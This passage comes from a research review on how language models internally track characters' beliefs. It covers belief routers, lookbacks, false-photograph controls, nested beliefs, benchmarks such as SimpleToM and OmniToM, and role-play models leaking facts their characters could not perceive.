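Steele and colleagues report no such deletion for the value slot. The high transfer between belief and reality doesn't replace that test, because a direction that merely pushed the answer towards "red" might do so for both questions. The missing test probably isn't a serious problem, since the model has to get the colour from the colour word somehow, but the evidence for the value slot is weaker than the evidence for the router.

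The size of the effects is also uncertain. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with the simpler method of copying the whole activation vector, which involves no training and so shows what the model itself passes on. DAS changed the output more than copying the whole vector did at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested in six small models. At one word of a film review, copying the whole vector produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying the DAS direction produced 86%. Most of the excess came from training DAS to make its effect as large as possible. Steele and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones, which shows that the training found something, but they don't report the effect of copying the whole vector, which would show how much of the router's perfect score reflects the model's own processing.

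One of their controls also failed. If a question already asks about a belief, copying in the belief router from another prompt should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted some answers. Steele and colleagues think the donor prompts produce activations slightly outside the model's normal range for such questions. On Mistral-7B, the control was uninformative, because only 67% of answers stayed the same, close to the 63% for a random subspace. The copied subspace therefore does something besides selecting belief, at least in Qwen.

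The experiments also used a narrow range of stories, with only three main templates, short names and a handful of colours, and the models had 7 or 14 billion parameters. A router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on a single verb, but the researchers checked this only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nobody has tested whether the same routers operate in an ordinary short story.

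### Two characters who disagree

In all the router experiments on belief and reality, only one person's belief differs from the facts, so the belief router could represent "what Anna thinks", "what somebody thinks" or "the colour that isn't real". Any of these would lead the model to output "blue". Zhu and colleagues' experiments with Noor had the same limitation.

Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, Ben believes it is green, and it is actually red. Choosing belief over reality still leaves two possible colours. The model could have a separate router for each character, or one router for all beliefs and a label for whose belief each one is, like the binding labels that link Bob to the beer.

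Some evidence suggests that models can use several routers. In their companion study, Steele and colleagues found that the router for what someone used to believe and the router for what the same person believes now could not substitute for each other at all. But "used to" is a common phrase that appears throughout training, whereas a new story can pair the names Anna and Ben with any belief, so a model would have to build a router for each character anew in every story.

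A single router combined with character labels seems more likely, because it would need no extra mechanism for each added character. Prakash and colleagues also showed that a label for the character in the question helps the model find the right drink. But their stories never required the model to choose between two conflicting values for the same cup. Steele and colleagues say it is still open whether routers for two different non-real contexts are separate.

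In a simple experiment, researchers could use DAS to find a subspace at the question that changes the answer from Anna's "blue" to Ben's "green", then check what else it changes. If the model uses one router plus labels, this subspace should also change whose belief the model reports in other stories, but shouldn't turn a question about a belief into one about reality. Copying the original belief router from a question about Ben into one about Anna should then leave the answer at "blue". If each character has a separate router, copying Ben's should change the answer to "green".

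### How the router fits with lookbacks

Steele and colleagues see their account as extending the lookback account. In their description, an asserted belief is written directly into the value slot, while a lookback computes a derived belief and writes it there.

The second half of this is hard to take literally because of the word order. In the example about Carol, "blue" comes before the sentence that says whom she saw, so the model can't write her belief into the slot at that word. It can store the colour when Anna paints the cup, then use the information about Carol to select that token later. On this reading, the lookback reads from the slot rather than filling it. That would also explain why asserted and derived beliefs share a subspace, since in both cases the model retrieves a colour word from the prompt.

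The two accounts are then fairly consistent. The value slot at "blue" is the payload that attention retrieves. The router at the question would be part of the pointer, and what the probe reads at the colour word could be part of the matching address. Prakash and colleagues' account covers the character and the object, and the router adds whether the question is about a belief or a fact.

The match between router and pointer is still a conjecture. A pointer works through attention, whereas Steele and colleagues changed the residual stream at the question, a change that can also affect the answer in other ways. They say that showing the two are the same would require intervening on the attention queries and keys. They also locate the slot and router only to within a broad band of layers, not in particular attention heads.

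In Llama-3-70B, activations copied from the last token acted as a pointer at some layers and carried the word itself a few layers later. Another test is to copy the last token's whole activation vector from a donor at successive layers. If the router is part of that pointer, the same change should appear. Copying from a donor about Ben's green bowl in the middle layers should make the model say "blue", the colour Anna believes, and copying in later layers should make it say "green".

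## Whether the machinery is specific to minds

If Anna thinks a red cup is blue, a model tracking her belief must keep that color separate from the real one. Much the same problem arises when a red cup is blue in a painting or was blue yesterday, though neither case involves a mind. The model could have parts devoted to what people believe, or it could use one general method for any value that differs from the present facts.

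Linguists have a similar disagreement. Formal semantics, which describes meaning using logic, treats belief, time and fiction separately because they permit different inferences. Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens were the same man, so if Twain was in Paris yesterday, Clemens was too. But Anna can believe that Twain was in Paris without believing that Clemens was. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed instead that phrases like "Anna believes", "in the painting" and "yesterday" all have the same function of opening a partial scene, which Fauconnier called a mental space. The same cup can appear in several spaces and have a different colour in each.

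### Beliefs, paintings and the past

In their companion study, Steele and colleagues tested which view fits language models, using Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B. In a typical prompt, the cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, and the text ends with "Consider the cup." Other prompts replace the painting with a film, a dream, a belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, a possibility or a hypothetical, for nine kinds of context in all.

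Linear probes on Qwen at the final word "cup" could read the cup's real colour with 96% accuracy and its colour in the painting with 94%, where guessing would give 25%. A probe that distinguished painting from reality for the cup also worked for a bowl in the same scene. Another probe, which distinguished film from reality, worked across properties as different as height and wealth. The models therefore seem to mark which context a value belongs to, regardless of the object or property.

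The researchers then used distributed alignment search to find an eight-dimensional subspace that switched the model's answer to the non-real colour in one kind of context. They applied it unchanged to the other kinds. On the same scale as before, a score of 1 would mean full transfer.

| Model | Average transfer | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
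| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The threshold for a shared mechanism was set in advance at 0.7, and two of the three models only just passed it. The test covered five of the nine kinds of context, so the causal evidence is narrower than the probe results. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred least well in all three models.

Belief didn't stand out from the other contexts. Probes transferred better within groups of similar contexts, such as belief and reported speech, than between groups, but belief was no further from hypotheticals than from anything else. No prompt tested whether models treat "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" as interchangeable when describing what someone believes. The result is therefore about how models store and select values, and models might still handle the special logic of belief in some other way.

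The result was similar for values that the model has to infer. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace that controlled beliefs inferred from what a character saw also controlled inferred colours in paintings, with a transfer of 0.996.

The transfer test has the same weakness as the belief experiments, because with only one context besides reality, a subspace that encodes only "the colour that isn't real" would pass the test. When a prompt contains two non-real contexts, their routers can separate completely, as they did for past and present beliefs. They also separated completely for a photograph and a painting of that photograph, so the separation doesn't depend on minds either.

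### What a model reports and what it reasons with

The companion study also tested whether a model reasons with the same value it reports. The prompts gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The researchers trained one subspace to change the model's answer about the colour, and another to change its answer about who should receive the object.

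| Subspace trained to change | Colour changed (Qwen) | Recipient changed (Qwen) | Colour changed (Falcon3) | Recipient changed (Falcon3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| The recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Steele and colleagues could make Qwen report a different colour while it still sent the object to the original person. The separation was much less clean in Falcon3, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. They tested only one rule and ran each of these experiments once per model.

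These prompts contained no beliefs, but if the result extends to beliefs, changing a model's answer about what Anna thinks may not change its prediction of what she will do. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' results, where steering with a direction found using belief questions helped much less on questions about actions.

### The outdated photograph

Suppose somebody photographs Sally's chocolate in the basket before Anne moves it to the box. The photograph still shows the chocolate in the basket, just as Sally still believes it is there. Psychologists use such stories as a control because following them requires keeping an old state apart from the current one, but doesn't require attributing a belief to anyone.

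*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026) used this control on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks. Matched prompts varied the belief, the state of the world and the correct answer independently. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an earlier representation differed from the current state of the world. These heads affected the answer whether the earlier representation was a person's belief or a photograph. A different group, in later layers, fetched the answer word.

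Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting such divergence. The study is an undergraduate thesis on one model, so its result needs to be replicated elsewhere. Two broader studies are relevant to the same question.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a method from brain imaging. They gave ten models ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories, and picked the 1% of units (single numbers in the activations) that responded most strongly to the belief stories. Setting these units to zero hurt performance on ToMi questions more than setting random units to zero did, but only in four of the ten models. Units they picked for responding to language mattered in every model they tested. Ten stories of each kind is a small sample for choosing among more than 100,000 units, so the mixed result could partly be noise.

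*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used far more stories, with 100 in each condition, and tested 20 models. Its controls included outdated photographs, descriptions of people and physical explanations, so a unit wouldn't be selected just for responding to the mention of a person. Removing the selected units lowered scores on theory-of-mind tasks, but only slightly more than removing the same number of units that didn't distinguish the stories. On the scale of the paper's statistical model, the total effect was 0.25 and the excess over this control was 0.06.

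Thirteen of the models also answered questions about which box contains what. For most ways of choosing the units, including the false-belief stories, the damage was greater on this task than on the theory-of-mind tasks. Units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs seem to matter most for a task with no people in it. The box task offers more possible answers than most of the others, so it may be easier to disrupt, but the result still counts against the idea that part of the model is devoted to minds.

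### Heads for belief and heads for fact

The best evidence for specialised parts comes from the Mechanist experiments that Wang and colleagues report. In these experiments, James wrongly believes that the World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The experiments include questions about his belief, questions about reality, and questions about the fact that don't mention James.

Mechanist used 227 facts, each paired with a false alternative. It estimated how sensitive the correct answer was to the weights in each attention head and excluded heads that mattered strongly for the plain facts. It then switched off the remaining candidate heads. A set of heads counted as localised only if accuracy on its own kind of question fell by at least 30 points, well beyond the effect of switching off random heads. Accuracy on the other kinds could fall by at most 10 points, and the model's ability to predict ordinary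 text had to stay nearly the same.

In Pythia-1B, the single belief head and the set of three reality heads both met this standard. Switching off the belief head and switching off the reality heads produce opposite errors, which psychologists also see in people. Without the belief head, the model tends to answer with the fact when asked what James thinks. This is egocentric interference, in which one's own knowledge overrides someone else's belief. Without the reality heads, it tends to answer that the final really is in Los Angeles. This is altercentric interference, in which another person's belief distorts one's judgement of the facts.

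Large models make egocentric errors too. In a multiple-choice stress test, GPT-5.4 answered every question about the facts correctly but only 49% of those about the false belief.

These heads may not be specific to *belief*. Mechanist compared belief with reality, but not with non-mental representations such as a painting or an out-of-date leaflet. The prompt also states James's belief, so a head that copies a stated answer would pass the test. Pythia-1B's training fits this simpler explanation. The model already did well on questions about James after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, while its accuracy on the reality questions, which require an answer other than the one stated in the prompt, improved later and more gradually.

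Pythia's heads are unlikely to explain how a model infers a belief, because Pythia models don't seem to infer beliefs. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* found that they performed at chance on false-belief stories regardless of size. The more capable Olmo2 models generally learned to report basic facts about a scene before they succeeded on false-belief questions. We would expect this order if belief tracking builds on general tracking, but easier skills tend to come first anyway.

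The heads also differ from model to model, and the reality heads are more spread out in larger models. Three were enough in OLMo-1B, but Mechanist had to use the top 25 in OLMo-7B. A simple follow-up would replace "James believes" with "an old leaflet says" and switch off the same belief head. If accuracy on questions about the leaflet's claim fell as much as accuracy on questions about James's belief, the head would not be specific to minds.

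### A few sensitive parameters

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual weights that matter for false-belief tasks. They picked the weights to which they estimated the answers were most sensitive, leaving out those that also mattered for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced each chosen weight with the average of the others in its matrix, changing at most five weights in every 100,000.

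The tasks included stories like the one about the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", and versions in which the character knows what is inside. The table gives scores before and after the change.

| Model | False belief about contents | Character knows the contents | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66 → 32 | 95 → 82 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88 → 96 | 90 → 67 | 61 → 52 |
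| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19 → 55 | 77 → 40 | 38 → 38 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 74 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 62 → 63 |

Llama-3-8B's results fit the main claim, but two of the other models got better at questions about false beliefs and worse at questions where the character was informed. That looks more like a shift towards repeating the label than losing the ability to track beliefs. Wu and colleagues also tried changing many different proportions of each model's weights and reported the proportion that lowered theory-of-mind performance most, which exaggerates the effect. Random changes of the same kind did no comparable damage, so the chosen weights are certainly important for something.

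The sensitive weights appear to be involved in how the models handle position. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so that attention can take distance into account. The sensitive weights are concentrated in the dimensions where this encoding produces the largest activations. Changing these weights made most models worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one, and lowered most models' scores on the MMLU knowledge exam. Jamba, which doesn't use rotary encoding, was largely unaffected.

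So the same change damages general position handling. A lookback depends on a query matching the right key, so anything that disturbs this match will harm false-belief answers along with every other task that requires finding a particular word. I therefore count this study as evidence that belief tracking depends on ordinary attention, although its results are often described differently.

### What could still be specific to minds

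Most of these findings don't conflict, because separate heads can read from and write to the same subspace. Steele and colleagues found that the subspace was largely shared between contexts, but in the same models, the eight heads that contributed most to the painted colour in the output were entirely different from the eight for the real colour. Mechanist's split between what James thinks and what is true may be the same kind of split that a painting produces.

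AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units in four models, and that finding is harder to dismiss. Sahin's results don't rule out such units, because a model can have some heads that matter for both beliefs and photographs and others that matter only for beliefs.

If any of the machinery is specific to minds, it is most likely the step that works out what somebody saw. A photograph shows the same thing whoever is in the room, but Noor's belief about the milk depends on whether she noticed the swap. The photograph control leaves this step out, so it can't show whether the step is general. A security camera would be a better control because it records the swap only if it is switched on, and the model would have to say what the recording shows. If the visibility lookback also handles the camera, little machinery specific to minds will be left.

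A general mechanism strengthens the case that models use labels, rather than separate circuitry, to tell characters apart. If one subspace can be used for both a belief and a hypothetical, there is little reason to expect a different subspace for each character.

A model could use the same machinery for different contexts without confusing their contents. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy did not steadily decline as the number of contexts for one object rose from one to four. Four people who disagree about the same cup would be a harder test, because the word "believes" would introduce all four contexts and only the names would distinguish them.

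## Where belief tracking fails: small models, many characters and beliefs about beliefs

Most experiments so far have examined questions that models answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about why models go wrong. When asked what Anna thinks, a model can fail at any of three steps. It has to link each fact to the right character (binding), infer what Anna saw, and select her belief rather than what is actually true. A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed, but if researchers carry out one step for the model and the error disappears, that step was probably the problem.

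### Small models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models with publicly available weights on 192 short passages. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In another version, David is there when she moves it. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or a similar phrase about where he looks for it. Every passage mentions each place twice, and the researchers varied which place was mentioned first and which last.

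They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{garage}) - \log p(\text{fridge})$$

A positive number means the model favours the place where David left the wine. A model counts as sensitive to what David knows if the number is reliably higher when he did not see the wine being moved. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive.

Even that is a weak test, because a model whose log odds rise from −3 to −1 is sensitive but still answers "fridge" both times. On average, the models chose the right place 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, OLMo-2-13B, reached 74.5%, and people scored 82.7%.

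Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a clear effect of its own. Seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive, but none beat OLMo-2-13B. They scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

The 73.4% came from Llama-3-70B, which had answered over 90% of the questions about Bob and Carla correctly. The prompts about Bob and Carla gave explicit rules about who could see what, but here the model had to infer that David missed the move because he was out. Inferring what a character saw may therefore be the weak step. This is only a conjecture, because the two tests also differ in format, and Trott and colleagues didn't ask where the wine really was.

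They also asked how much of people's performance the statistics of language could explain. These models are trained only on text, so if those statistics were enough, knowing whether David saw the move would not improve predictions of people's answers based on a model's log odds. For every model, it improved the predictions a good deal.

Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "thinks" than after "looks for", and the size of the human effect was in the middle of the models' range. Models may learn this difference because writers often use "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false. Word statistics could therefore explain how people react to the verb, but these models don't explain people's much stronger reaction to what David saw.

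Steele and colleagues found a sharper boundary, between 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the story in which Anna and Ben paint a cup different colours and Carol sees only one of them. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed. Pythia-2.8b repeated the last colour mentioned, Falcon3-3B was unreliable, and Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which painter acted last. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task whichever painter acted last.

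Part of this boundary comes from how the researchers posed the task. After four worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B again scored 87%, but the order no longer mattered. It could evidently work out Carol's belief from what she saw once the task was clear. Examples didn't help it when a character's belief conflicted with a stated fact. It learned a strategy from them that depended on the order of the clauses, while the 7-billion-parameter version improved to 95%.

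Qwen2.5-3B seems to struggle with selecting a character's belief over reality. The behavioural difference is clear, but this explanation is a conjecture, because Steele and colleagues looked for belief routers only in larger models. Their companion study found directions in Qwen2.5-3B that switch its answer to a non-real colour, so the model may have a usable router that the question doesn't set correctly.

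### Larger casts

Binding should be harder with more characters, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that positional labels become imprecise in the middle of a long list. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, tested the effect of cast size with StorySim, a program that generates stories by filling in random moves between rooms around a few planned events. In the basic plan, Bob meets Alice in one room and sees her leave for a second. She later moves to a third room without his knowledge, so Bob should think she is still in the second.

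Twelve students averaged 96% on such questions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, scored 100% when a five-event story copied the Sally-Anne test exactly, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

Getachew and Saparov then added characters while keeping the stories at 100 events. This barely changed either model's accuracy on belief questions, and GPT-4 improved on the matching questions about where people went.

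The added characters are bystanders who take over some of the random moves, and the question still concerns only Bob and Alice. The experiment shows that the two models can ignore bystanders, but it doesn't test whether they can track ten people who disagree about where Alice is.

Binding may be fairly robust in ordinary stories, too. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track who and what is where. People found this harder as the stories gained entities and relations, and their accuracy on one version of the task fell from 87.2% to 65.0%. These results make binding a less likely cause of belief errors, but they don't rule it out because the study didn't test beliefs.

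Getachew and Saparov varied the time between the move Bob saw and the one he missed, and found no significant bias towards recent events. Such a bias could lead a model that loses track of Bob's belief to give Alice's true location, which is also her most recent one. GPT-4's most common failure was to reply that it didn't have enough information, while R1 often ran out of space while reasoning.

When the models named a wrong room, it was usually the first one where the two characters had been together. Bob saw Alice leave that room, so the models seem to have found their meeting but failed to infer what he learned when she left. But a lookback that fetched the wrong one of Alice's many moves could produce the same answer, and the researchers didn't examine activations.

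### Beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. In Steele and colleagues' test, Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red. The model should complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue".

Base models of every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters, failed when they only had to complete the sentence. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 9%, far below chance, because it kept giving the true colour. The version tuned to follow instructions scored 94%.

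Tuning may not have created the ability. Worked examples barely helped the base model, but instructions to work out Ben's belief first and then Anna's view of it raised its accuracy to about 99%. The same prompt brought Qwen2.5-14B to 100%. This suggests that the base models had stored the colours but failed to select the nested belief when they weren't given the steps.

However, a model can pass this test without representing a belief about a belief. Anna is right about what Ben thinks, so a model that ignores "Anna thinks" and reports Ben's belief will also answer "blue".

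The same weakness affects one of Steele and colleagues' two mechanistic findings. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained to change answers about simple beliefs also changed answers about second-order ones. Transfer was 0.90 in this direction and 1.00 in the reverse. They conclude that both kinds of belief use the same value slot, which is plausible, but transfer would also be high if the model were just answering the simpler question when asked about second-order beliefs.

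The other finding avoids the problem by using three colours. Suppose a cup is red, Ben thinks it is blue, and he has fooled Anna into believing that he thinks it is green. What Ben thinks then differs from what Anna thinks he thinks. In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, second-order questions had their own router, and neither it nor the router for simple beliefs could replace the other (the transfer was 0.00 both ways). Each finding comes from a single model. A separate router for nested beliefs also doesn't show that each character has one, because the two kinds of question differ in depth as well as in whose view they concern.

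Larger models made no errors on the cup test, but long stories are still difficult for them. In a 2026 revision of the StorySim study, Getachew and Saparov gave newer models 100-event stories and asked where one character thinks a second character believes a third is. For comparison, they asked about the same event without mentioning beliefs, namely where the third character went when all three were in the same room. Every model did much worse on the belief question. GPT-5.4's accuracy on it differed from GPT-4's by only 9 percentage points, despite the two-year gap between the models.

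The plain question specifies which meeting matters, and the models then usually find the right move. This is fairly good evidence that binding is not the main problem. The models struggle to work out which meeting the belief depends on, a step that requires combining what each character saw with whose view the question asks for.

### Belief graphs outside the model

An older experiment did both of those steps for the model. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymbolicToM, the system with hand-designed stores mentioned earlier. It keeps a graph $B_{p_1 \ldots p_m}$ for each chain of characters, recording what $p_1$ thinks $p_2$ thinks, and so on, about where things are. With $n$ characters and chains of length $m$, this takes $n^m$ graphs, so three characters need nine graphs for second-order beliefs, and ten characters need 1,000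 for third-order beliefs.

For each sentence, the program finds the set $W$ of characters who witnessed the event. It then applies a simple rule:

$$B_{p_1 \ldots p_m} \text{ changes only if } p_1, \ldots, p_m \in W$$

If Marta moves the wine while David is out, only she is in $W$. Her graph changes, but David's graph and her graph of what David thinks stay the same. To answer a question, the program picks the right graph, gives the language model only the sentences that graph represents, and asks it simply where the wine is.

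One of their tests, unlike StorySim's cast experiment, had three characters who ended up with different beliefs about the same object. One leaves before the first move, another sees that move but misses the next, and the third makes the last move alone. GPT-4 answered 62% of second-order questions correctly by itself and 100% with the graphs. The graphs raised LLaMA-13B's score from 36% to 84%. The third character may not have been what made the test hard, because GPT-4 scored only 58% on a longer story with two characters.

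These gains show that the models could usually answer once the program had worked out who saw what and selected a perspective. Because the program did both, the gains don't show which step the models had been failing at. Later results on the cup test partly support Sclar and colleagues' doubts about scale. Large base models still failed the plain version, but instruction tuning fixed that without external graphs.

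### Writing out every character's beliefs

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce something like these graphs themselves. Given a short story, a model had to list the facts, each character's beliefs, and the characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs. The benchmark contains 895 stories and 22,343 reference entries.

The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the model's entries that match the reference list and $R$ is the share of the reference list that the model found. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100. Scores dropped from facts to beliefs.

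| Model | Facts | Beliefs about the world | Beliefs about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 86.1 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

Nesting made little further difference for most models. Bawatneh and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in tracking who has which information.

Some of the drop may come from the task itself, because the facts are written in the story, while many beliefs are only implied and it is unclear which ones are worth listing. Another language model wrote the reference lists, and a third judged whether the answers matched them. Replacing the judge raised scores by 14 to 19 points, so the absolute scores are unreliable.

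In a second task, Bawatneh and colleagues avoided the problem of what to list by supplying the beliefs and asking models to label them in several ways, including whether the information was private, shared or public. Models got that label right only 56–75% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common label. This supports their conclusion that models have trouble inferring who knows what, though it doesn't show what happens inside the models.

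Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly, but wrote in their lists that a character knew about an event that happened while the character was away. The models produced the lists separately from the answers, so they may not have relied on these errors when answering. Still, the errors show that a correct answer isn't evidence that a model has a complete record of everyone's beliefs.

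Even a score for complete lists can mislead if most of what people believe is true. In one test in *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), copying the true calendars into each person's beliefs gets 98.5% of entries right. But it gets only 20% of people's beliefs entirely right, and none of the outdated entries, the ones that require a separate perspective.

### Predicting what a character will do

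A model can also correctly identify what a character knows but fail to use it when predicting or judging what the character does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

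| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question. Scores of 10% to 25% on the last one mean a model consistently judges Mary as if she knew about the mould. GPT-5 is the newest model in an updated version of the study, so the results may not hold for today's strongest models.

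The scores in the first column probably overstate what models understand, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on this question but only 22.1% on what the character will do. This looks more like a preference for "no" than an understanding of what the character knows.

Gu and colleagues found better evidence of a real gap in a further experiment, which put the first question and the model's own answer into the prompt before asking the second. Accuracy on what the character will do rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o, so these models could use the character's ignorance once it was written down. The reminder's effect on judging whether the action was reasonable varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but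 GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% and Llama-3.1-405B only 25.8%.

Telling a model to think step by step worked less well. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o wrote at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. Its reasoning never mentioned that the neighbour couldn't know about the snake.

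This failure suggests a problem in selecting Mary's belief. "What will Mary do?" has no verb like "thinks" to signal that her belief matters, so the model may default to the facts. Trott and colleagues' comparison of "thinks" with "looks for" fits this explanation, especially since larger models reacted more strongly to the verb. The explanation is still a conjecture because these experiments changed only the text. Researchers could test it by copying a belief router from a question about what Mary thinks into one about what she will do.

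The reverse also happens, and in more recent models. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, models had to carry out a transport task and then fill in a table of what each person believed. When the researchers supplied the route, models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters completed every transport in the main comparison, but never produced an entirely correct table. These models clearly didn't need to work out what everyone had seen along the way to complete the transport. Claude's tables were 93.9% accurate after routes it chose itself and 69.0% accurate after supplied ones, while Gemini's were perfect in both cases. Different routes can lead people to observe different things, so Claude's two scores aren't for identical questions.

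## Speaking as a character who should not know what the prompt says

In the tests so far, a model answers questions about characters from outside the story. In games and simulations, a model often has to speak as one of the characters. A game's software records who is in each room, who can hear whom and which languages everyone speaks, and it may pass much of that record to the model that writes Carla's next line. If Carla missed what Bob said, the model may still have Bob's words in its prompt, and it must then write her line as if she never heard them.

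Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured how often models can write as a character without using information in the prompt that the character shouldn't know. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less. In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, Gemma-4-31B has the character answer that they were talking about a mirror in the warehouse.

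### Net use

A character might also name the right place by luck, so Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In one pair, Alex says that the glove is in the church (version A) or that the broom is in the stairwell (version B), and a flag in the prompt marks his words as inaudible to a volunteer named Mira Sen. The model, writing as Mira, must then answer a question about the item and its location.

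A reply uses the target if it names the object or place from its own version, and it uses the foil if it names the object or place from the other version. Net use is the average difference over $N$ replies:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T_i - F_i\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ uses the target and 0 if it doesn't, and $F_i$ does the same for the foil.

| Mira's replies | Version A | Version B | Net use |
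|---|---|---|---|
| She names the glove in A and the broom in B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100 points |
| She guesses "the church" both times | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 points |
| She says both times that she doesn't know | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 points |

Qwen3.5-9B scored 100 on this pair. Speaking as Mira, it said "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church" in version A and made the same claim about the broom and the stairwell in version B. When asked in a separate prompt whether Mira had heard Alex, the model answered no for both versions.

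A model that never revealed anything would have a net use of zero, so Zhang also reports permitted use, the share of replies that name the fact when the character *can* perceive it. A simple word-matching program scored the replies, and its labels for whether a reply used the fact matched human labels in 773 of 782 cases.

### Speech the character didn't understand or hear

The first set of scenes tested 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. The hidden speech was either in a language the character didn't speak (Chinese, Japanese or Spanish) or in English that the character couldn't hear. The prompt stated in several ways that the character couldn't understand or hear the speech.

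| What the prompt contains | Average net use |
|---|---|
| Foreign speech, and a list of the languages the character speaks | 66.7 |
| Foreign speech, with a flag that the character didn't understand it | 45.1 |
| Foreign speech, the list, and a sentence that the character doesn't speak the language | 34.0 |
| English speech, with a flag that it was inaudible | 72.2 |
| English speech, the flag, and narration that the character couldn't hear it | 46.4 |

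Every model scored at least 45 points when given only the list of languages or only the inaudibility flag. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the target, so the characters were getting the facts from the speech. One character described words it couldn't have heard as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

Clearer wording reduced the leak but rarely stopped it. With the added sentence about the language, the leak fell below 20 points in only three models. The wording also affects which kind of ignorance looks harder. When the prompt uses a flag for each kind, speech the character didn't hear leaks 27 points more than speech the character didn't understand. When the prompt instead narrates that the character can't hear the speech, and uses a list of languages to show what the character can't understand, the unheard speech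 leaks 20 points less.

Most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. In a separate prompt, Zhang asked each model, out of character, whether the character had understood the speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Across the scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. For unheard speech, nine models answered correctly at least 87% of the time, but Phi-4 did so only 34% of the time and Nemotron-3-Nano 54%. Some of these two models' leaks therefore probably come from misreading the flag.

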